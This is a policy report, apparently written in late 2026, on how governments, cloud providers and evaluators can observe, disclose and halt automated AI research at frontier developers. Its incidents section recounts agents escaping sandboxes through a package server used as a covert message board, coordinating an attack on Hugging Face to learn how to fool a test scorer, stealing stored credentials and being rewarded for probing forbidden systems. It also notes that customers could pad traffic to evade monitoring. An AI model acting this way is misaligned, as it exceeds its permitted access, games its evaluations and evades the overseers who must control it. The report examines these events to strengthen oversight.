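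Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model used only inside the company that built it is disputed. The Act's duties fall on those who put models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Read narrowly, this would let a developer run an unreleased research agent for a year without owing the Commission anything. The broader reading relies on recital 97, an explanatory passage that treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into a product or service. The recital exempts purely internal processes only if they aren't essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. An agent that writes most of a company's next product is arguably essential to providing it. The narrow reading seems to fit the main text better, because building the next model is plainly development.

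Several bills in the US Congress address internal use more directly. The table compares two of them with the existing laws.

| Law or bill | Reports relevant to internal use | Recipient | Timing | Start or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Risk framework; summaries of risk assessments; critical incidents | Public (framework); Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
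| RAISE Act (New York) | Risk framework; safety incidents | Public (framework); state regulator | Incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Models above the training threshold; serious incidents, if the Act applies | European Commission | Models within two weeks; incidents without undue delay | August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | How risk reviews affect decisions to use a model internally; summaries of internal risk; critical incidents | Public (framework); Department of Commerce | Periodic summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Bill, July 2026 |
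| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models that can materially accelerate AI research | US government | When a model shows that ability unprompted | Bill, June 2026 |

The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses the danger most directly, because it would make an internal model's ability to speed up AI research reportable. But its trigger, "materially accelerate", is vague. Coding agents arguably met it some time ago, and a company could argue for years that its own agents had not.

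The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would take a softer approach and let companies decline to take part in federal testing. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that the bill would let testers ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work gets no human review, and ask how they made those estimates.

The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for such bills, but the main obstacle is still President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules and could veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats will have at least 250 and 56. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for such laws, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that there are signs incident reporting and whistleblower protection might win large majorities in both parties. He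 also suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

### What a cloud provider can observe

A cloud provider knows who is paying for its chips, how many they rent, of what type and for how long, because it needs this information to bill them. It can learn this without reading any of the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers keep records of their largest AI customers and check what those customers report.

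A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run from the number and type of chips a customer rents and how long the customer rents them. Suppose a developer rents 12,000 H100s for 100 days. At full speed each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the developer could have done at most about 10^26 operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 15 to 35 per cent of full speed, which gives about 1.5 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The provider could therefore tell that a single run of that length would exceed the EU's threshold but almost certainly not California's.

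Automated research is harder to spot because it doesn't require any single large run. If the developer moved half of those chips from customer service to research agents, its cloud bill would stay the same.

Network traffic could help a cloud provider tell what a cluster is being used for. The chips in a large training run exchange results after every step, so the provider should see regular bursts across thousands of servers at once. Agents and chatbots produce less orderly traffic, most of it within small groups of servers. A chatbot service also receives requests from the public, which usually rise and fall with the time of day. A cluster that is busy day and night, with little outside traffic and no regular bursts, might well be running research agents.

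A customer's workload might also be generating training data or running a long scientific calculation. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to identify from traffic because it alternates between running a model and updating it. A provider would also struggle to tell a developer's small experiments from thousands of other customers' work. Traffic patterns could give a government a reason to ask questions, but they would be poor proof of how much research AI was doing. A customer who knew about the monitoring could also add meaningless traffic.

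Goemans and colleagues consider similar monitoring as a way to catch customers who misuse AI, and suggest combining weak signals. For example, a sudden rise in chip use together with an automated warning about dangerous content could justify inspecting a few specific logs, unless the customer had a known legitimate reason. But they doubt that reading content on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, given privacy concerns, contract terms and the cost of monitoring. Some object that even checking customers' identities conflicts with privacy rules. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services, so they know the practical problems well, but their employer would bear some of the costs.

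Rival cloud providers would also have to cooperate. If the developer in the example rented 1,200 chips from each of ten providers, none would see more than a tenth of its activity.

The larger difficulty is that many providers aren't independent of the developers they would be watching. Google DeepMind's research runs in Google's own data centres, so Google would be reporting on itself. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If one of these investors raised an alarm, it could lose a large customer and some of the value of its investment. SpaceX has a different conflict because it rents data-centre capacity to competitors. Anthropic, for example, has good reason not to want a rival studying its traffic, even for a regulator. Cloud records are therefore most useful where the provider and developer have few other ties, which rules out many of the leading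 developers.

### Government testers and their access

Governments can also ask to test models before release. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI does so under voluntary agreements with the major developers, and that in October 2026 it was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

British testers could lose their access to new American models. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from them until the US had reviewed the models. AISI disclosed the same month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

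The US has the companies within its borders, but its testing body is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as capable but notes that no company or federal agency has to listen to them. In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies.

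### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators have made more progress than governments in gaining access to AI developers. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give them access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 29 September the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* notes that basic questions remained open, including who would pay, how much access evaluators would get and whom they would report to.

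Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for this and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is a poor choice by that standard, even if its staff are good.

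METR is in a stronger position because it takes no payment for its assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

The team has six people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that this is enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He is right that they can't check the research itself, because agents write far more than six people could read.

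Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If a company claims, for example, that it monitors all of its agents' traffic, a few people with access to the logs can look for traffic that the monitors missed. METR and Redwood Research found such a gap in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex. Apollo adds that the evaluators' findings must influence the company's decisions, which access alone doesn't guarantee.

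OpenAI moved more slowly, signing agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but finds that the access is narrower than Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord. If so, a company can comply with the auditor clause without giving any auditor an employee's view of its research.

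Evaluators also depend on staff being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make evaluators' interviews less informative.

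California's whistleblower protections might not cover an employee who has noticed only that research is suddenly going twice as fast. They apply when an employee reasonably believes that the company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law.

### The figures outsiders want

Better access would be more useful if outsiders agreed on what to measure. They could track much of the feedback loop if they knew how much of the research is automated, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement comes from AI's own ideas. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the first two. The third matters most, because a company could automate nearly everything without making faster progress. It is also the hardest to measure, since people and agents often develop an idea together.

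IFP's longer list builds on the work of Toner and colleagues. It includes staff numbers, how often people review or correct each type of task, and how the developer divides its computing among training, experiments and customers. IFP also wants each company to report how much better its internal models are than its public ones. That figure looks like the best place to start, because it would correct the error that misled outsiders in 2026 and an evaluator could check it by running the same tests on both models.

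AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as its letter to the prime minister, describes the evidence AISI thinks governments and the public need. The letter shows how much a government can learn when companies cooperate. It drew partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's agents were doing nearly six eight-hour workdays' worth of work per researcher each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. AISI acknowledged that many of its figures were the developers' own estimates, and that it didn't know when or by how much progress would speed up.

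AISI planned to follow the letter with draft standards on monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promised details before the G20 meeting in Miami. The standards will be voluntary. AISI had already said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop good practice rather than impose requirements.

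IFP also prefers voluntary disclosure for most of its list. It would have the law require only reports on risk management and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and publication of the principles a company trains its models to follow. The weakness is that companies choose what to publish. METR could tell that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the speed-up only because it had seen the private version.

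### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies object that some of this information would help their rivals. Anthropic says that compute and training details are commercially sensitive, and that other information could be useful to malicious actors. Its answer is to show the details to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. This protects the secrets, but the public has to trust the evaluators' judgement because it can't check their reasoning. IFP replies that the leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the general technical facts already. It accepts that a company may need to keep a breakthrough secret, but argues that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial harm.

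The security objection is stronger for raw access than for summary figures. Every outsider who can read training records or use an unreleased model is another person a spy could bribe or hack. A company could reduce the risk by making evaluators work on its own machines, under the same controls as staff. Publishing the percentage of experiments that AI directs would reveal far less, although it might still encourage a competitor to automate faster.

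Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies, which already collect many of these figures to run their own operations. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, which is 20 times the annual budget of the American testing centre. Small developers would find the same duties much harder to afford. Goemans and colleagues also warn that strict requirements on companies can favour established firms or turn into box-ticking. California's revenue threshold spares small developers most of that burden, but it could also exempt a small company with a very capable research agent and few customers.

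## Incidents and pauses at AI developers in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped large training runs within days of deciding to, but it took much longer to recognise that it needed to stop them.

### Warnings before the July attack

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment called a sandbox to contain them. But the agents could fetch software from a package server that OpenAI ran, and they used it to contact each other and reach the internet.

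OpenAI's technical report traces the problem back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get and left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun leaving their own. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the server as a message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

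On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The agents carried on until they overloaded the server late on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage discovered the intrusion, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

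OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong on three occasions and halted the tests once, for about two days. They had enough information to act, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

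The delay also affected the next round of tests. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI later found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that they sometimes earned rewards for it. In automated research, a model could likewise learn from a fault in its training before anyone understood it.

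The trouble came from persistence, a trait that developers want in a researcher. OpenAI reported in July that earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of a sandbox, but a new internal model often kept looking for ways around them. One example came from a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, which is an AI research task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the attack for METR and Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

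Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. One agent directed hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

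Over 50 agents joined the message board within hours of the first message. Inside Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines. A developer that checked on its agents once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening, even though the messages were on its own server. Internal records are of little use for stopping anything unless a human or an AI is reading them. Activity on the board fell sharply by the end of 13 July. Many of the runs had ended early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't tell why.

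Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's systems. The next day, staff investigating the attack found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The discovery might have taken longer if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, although Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's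 package server in its evidence.

OpenAI itself supplied the dates of its alerts and decisions. Its response was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work, and it could redact non-public information from their report. They also relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their findings on how the agents they studied behaved are stronger, because they had the messages and those agents' written reasoning.

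### Finding every copy of the model

A security tool alerted OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Before then, but more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious work could have prevented this if it had been in force and the alert had counted as severe enough.

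OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the model behind the attack and any models derived from it. Staff then found another saved version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

A complete halt therefore took ten days at a company that controlled the relevant machines and had strong reasons to hurry. Stopping a known job is quick, but a developer with many saved models and thousands of agents also has to find all the jobs. OpenAI has said it is building a company-wide tool that can find and halt tests according to the type of agent or task.

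The UK's AI Security Institute stopped its own tests much faster. MINT, a newsletter on AI research and policy, describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 28 July the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving its systems, and staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. A prepared team can act this quickly, but the institute was stopping a set of tests rather than interrupting its main business.

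### The pauses of the summer

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

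Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. Such a pause stops only part of the research cycle. Agents still allowed to work can analyse old results and test ideas on small models, so better methods are ready when the large run starts. OpenAI said the new security work had come at great cost and delayed its research, but it didn't say how much progress it had lost.

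The two main reasons OpenAI gave for the pause were the attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It added that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made stronger safeguards more urgent. Speed was therefore a factor, but OpenAI already had a serious incident to respond to, so the pause doesn't show whether a developer would stop only because research was going too fast.

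Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, because a developer can keep training a model in its other environments while the risky ones are closed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and in the autumn METR estimated the company's pace at about double the earlier one. The pause may have reduced the risk of another break-in, but there is little sign that it slowed Anthropic's research overall.

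### The broad pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot during a training run that was supposed to have no internet access. The model exploited a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, whereas in July the company took eight days to notice any sign of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. This was a real improvement, but OpenAI had been watching specifically for unauthorised internet access since July.

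OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. Without tools, a model can't run code or launch experiments, so this would have stopped nearly all automated research by OpenAI's best models. Less capable models could presumably continue. This pause came closer than any other in 2026 to what someone would need to interrupt a takeoff.

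OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. A few internal services still had outside connections for tasks such as logging, and in almost all of these services the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

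OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models with a stored copy of web material instead of live internet access. It intends to keep this restriction until its safeguards improve, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't say what improvement would be enough. The restriction was still in place on 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

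OpenAI itself decided that it was safe to resume. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, it said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, which does not rule out a harder one. The pause gave the company time for useful repairs, but 11 days is a short time to fix an environment where agents had just found flaws almost everywhere they looked.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, 22 days after training had resumed. Until then, anyone relying on its announcements could have believed that its most advanced research was still on hold. A government that wanted to use a pause to prepare for faster AI progress would need to know immediately when the pause ended.

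### Models held back from release

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in a November post that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

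Withholding a model from release protects the public from its direct use, but it doesn't necessarily slow research. OpenAI has separate stages for research, internal deployment and release, and reviews a model's safety before it moves to the next stage. A model could therefore pass the review for internal deployment, fail the one for release, and still be used for months to help build its successor.

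The roughly 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 is harder to interpret because this report does not establish who caused it or how. It therefore isn't evidence of what either a developer or a government can do. It was another voluntary stop if Anthropic chose it, but if a government forced it, it would be the only case here of an outsider halting anything at a developer.

### How the delays compare with the pace of research

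OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. This 84-day delay is the longest between a known event and its disclosure to an affected party. The Associated Press linked the September pause to the agents' probing of US government sites over the summer, whereas OpenAI attributes it to the incident in the training run.

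The table lists the main delays. A dash means that the date is not established.

| Event | Event to detection | Detection to halt | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest test breaches, April | — | — | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents' first message board, 12 May | About 14 days | About 40 days | About 12 weeks |
| Medicare portal access, 18 June | — | — | 84 days, to the government |
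| Control of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | 1 day | 8 days | About 6 weeks |
| Hugging Face breach, 11 July | 8 days, at OpenAI | 5.5 hours to the first stops; 10 days to the last | 5 days by Hugging Face; 10 by OpenAI |
| AI Security Institute's tests, July | — | Under 1 hour | 7 days after detection |
| Internet access in OpenAI's training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | Same day, by OpenAI's count | About 5 days |

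What a delay costs depends on how fast AI is improving. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles 1.58 times a year, so in 84 days it would complete:

1.58 × 84 ÷ 365 = 0.36 doublings

The software would be about 29 per cent more efficient by the time the government heard. If efficiency doubled every two months, as in the first step of the earlier toy example, it would double about 1.4 times in 84 days, making the software 2.6 times as efficient. The delay would be tolerable at the slower pace, but at the faster one a government would be responding to a system the developer had already replaced.

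The same calculation shows that the pauses delayed progress very little. If all software progress at OpenAI had stopped for the 11 days in September, the company would have lost about 0.05 doublings at the slower pace and 0.18 at the faster one.

The Medicare figure concerns notice of a security breach, and OpenAI might report a sudden acceleration sooner. But a breach is easier to recognise than an acceleration, because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did, or a server may fail. There are also established rules about whom to tell. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a wider review in July. That suggests its monitoring missed many incidents when they happened, even though each involved another organisation's systems.

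An acceleration in research might produce no such signs. Agents that found better training methods while staying inside their sandboxes would be doing what the developer wanted, and would not trigger an alert about stolen credentials or forbidden connections. Any signs of trouble would appear in figures the company has reason to welcome, such as efficiency gains per month. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

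All the pauses whose cause is known were voluntary and followed a visible security failure or a bad test result. They show that developers can stop expensive work when they are alarmed, but not that a developer would stop because its research was going unusually well. In August, Anthropic privately estimated its research speed-up at just below twofold, close to a threshold in its own safety policy, but the pause it announced that month was a response to security problems.

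## Legal and technical means of halting AI research from outside

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, and Fable 5 stayed off for roughly 18 days. This was the only known halt of 2026 that an outsider imposed on a leading developer.

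The order stopped people from using two models, but it didn't stop research. American staff could still lawfully use both, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. An outsider who wanted to halt automated research would need legal authority over the research and a practical way to stop the machines.

### Four possible targets

A call to "halt AI" can mean anything from cancelling one training run to ending advanced AI research worldwide. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, because nobody has attempted the larger halts.

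| Target | Who could act, and by what authority | Practical step | Speed | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | A court or agency, by an order to the developer | Staff cancel the job | Minutes, once staff have the order | Saved weights, code, all other jobs |
| One developer | A government, by emergency or export-control order; cloud providers, under their contracts | Close accounts, revoke credentials or cut power | Hours to days if the developer cooperates | Copied weights, trained staff, rival developers |
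| All developers in a country | A government, under a new law or a broad reading of emergency powers | Orders to every developer and large data centre | Days under emergency powers; months or years for a law | Foreign developers, published methods |
| All developers everywhere | Many governments, under a treaty | Inspectors at every large site, limits on training and research | Years, unless a crisis speeds up the talks | Hidden sites, small clusters, knowledge |

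Outside orders to halt research usually depend on the developer's own staff to carry them out. OpenAI took ten days to find every running copy of one family of models on machines it controlled, and a regulator who didn't know the systems would probably take longer. Shutting down a whole company is simpler in one respect, because nobody has to work out which computing jobs to stop.

A halt can be easy to undo. A cancelled training run can restart from its last saved copy. A closed company's researchers can join a rival, and a copy of a large model can fit on a single disk.

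### Closing accounts and cutting power

Cloud providers already cut off customers. The technical step is quick, but the decision can take weeks. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before taking it offline, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore it. Parler was back with another host about five weeks later. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit, about seven weeks after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance.

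A provider could stop a developer's agents and training runs on its machines in the same way, but only for a reason its contract allowed. Research that is lawful but unusually fast probably isn't such a reason. Governments could require cloud contracts to include it, but this has only been proposed. A developer that rented from several providers would lose only part of its computing unless they all acted together, and one that owned its data centres would lose none.

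Cutting a data centre's electricity would halt AI research there whether the developer owns or rents the site. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to have equipment for cutting their load during a grid emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, so using the equipment to stop AI research would need separate legal authority. A power cut would also affect everyone else who relied on the site, and the model weights would survive on disk.

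Many data centres have their own generators, but these can replace the grid only while they have fuel. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck a day. At that rate, a site as large as Colossus 2 would need nearly 70 trucks a day, and the authorities could easily block them. A site with gas turbines on a pipeline could keep running until someone closed the pipeline.

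### Controls built into chips

Chips could be built to need a digital licence to run at full speed, which their maker or a regulator would renew every few weeks. The regulator would halt a developer by no longer renewing the licences for its chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, discusses such licences.

No government has a kill switch for AI chips today. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches and shouldn't, partly because hackers could exploit them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, has the more modest aim of verifying where exported chips are. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports this bill and two others as ways of restraining China.

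Chip controls would also take effect slowly. Older chips would lack any new control hardware, and their owners could refuse to install software updates. In a takeoff lasting months, most of the developer's chips would predate the controls unless governments had required them years earlier.

### Emergency powers, courts and market rules

The June order relied on export controls. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these US powers against a particular frontier model. Under the rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the US. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone rather than try to separate its customers by nationality.

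Anthropic says the government acted on weak evidence. The government had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic found that the demonstration exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company objected that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic meant this as a criticism, but it also suggests how far a determined government could take this power. Stopping internal research would be harder, because an order about foreigners' access doesn't clearly apply to AI agents running in an American data centre under the supervision of American employees.

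Other emergency powers have similar limits. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat from abroad and deals mainly with transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Defense Production Act lets the president set priorities for contracts and scarce materials for national defence. A president might try to use it to direct chips away from research, but that reading of the Act is untested.

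A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. The person asking for it has to show that serious harm is imminent, which would be hard because outsiders know little about a developer's research. California's SB 53 gives the state little help, because its main penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

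Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models that are on the EU market. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over sales are strong, but it is disputed whether they cover a model that a developer uses only internally. An American company that left the European market could even give its research agents the chips that had been serving European customers.

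Amodei makes the clearest proposal to close this gap. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, he calls for a law that lets the government block the training and internal use of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, supports this power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), but expects the judgements to be contested because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. That would protect companies from orders as poorly explained as the one in June, but it could also delay a halt until it was too late to matter.

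### The case that a worldwide halt is feasible

Advanced AI depends on equipment that few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which weigh 200 tons each. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. Governments could therefore stop the production of new AI chips by monitoring a handful of firms.

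The chips already in use are also hard to hide in large numbers. Each uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, the power lines and the heat.

MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, turned this into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the US and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, 36 times the 10^24 limit.

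The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check on site that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspections. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions at first, and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects.

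The halt might last decades, and the conditions for ending it could include years of proven success at making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. They accept that the political will doesn't exist and suggest building up to the plan in stages.

### Objections and replies

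Many businesses and public services use the data centres where AI research takes place, so a government couldn't switch them off without causing serious damage. Even the prospect of slower development can lower share prices. After the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms raised the chance of limits on data centres, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent in a day and Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*. The draft treaty would keep the data centres running, so that customers could go on using existing AI models while training and research stopped.

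That answer works less well once AI agents do the research. Research agents, like chatbots, run on models that are already trained, so an inspector who checks only for training would miss them. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and wanted the halt to begin before anyone had built AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By late 2026 AI was already doing a large part of Anthropic's research under supervision, so a treaty that controls only training may no longer be enough.

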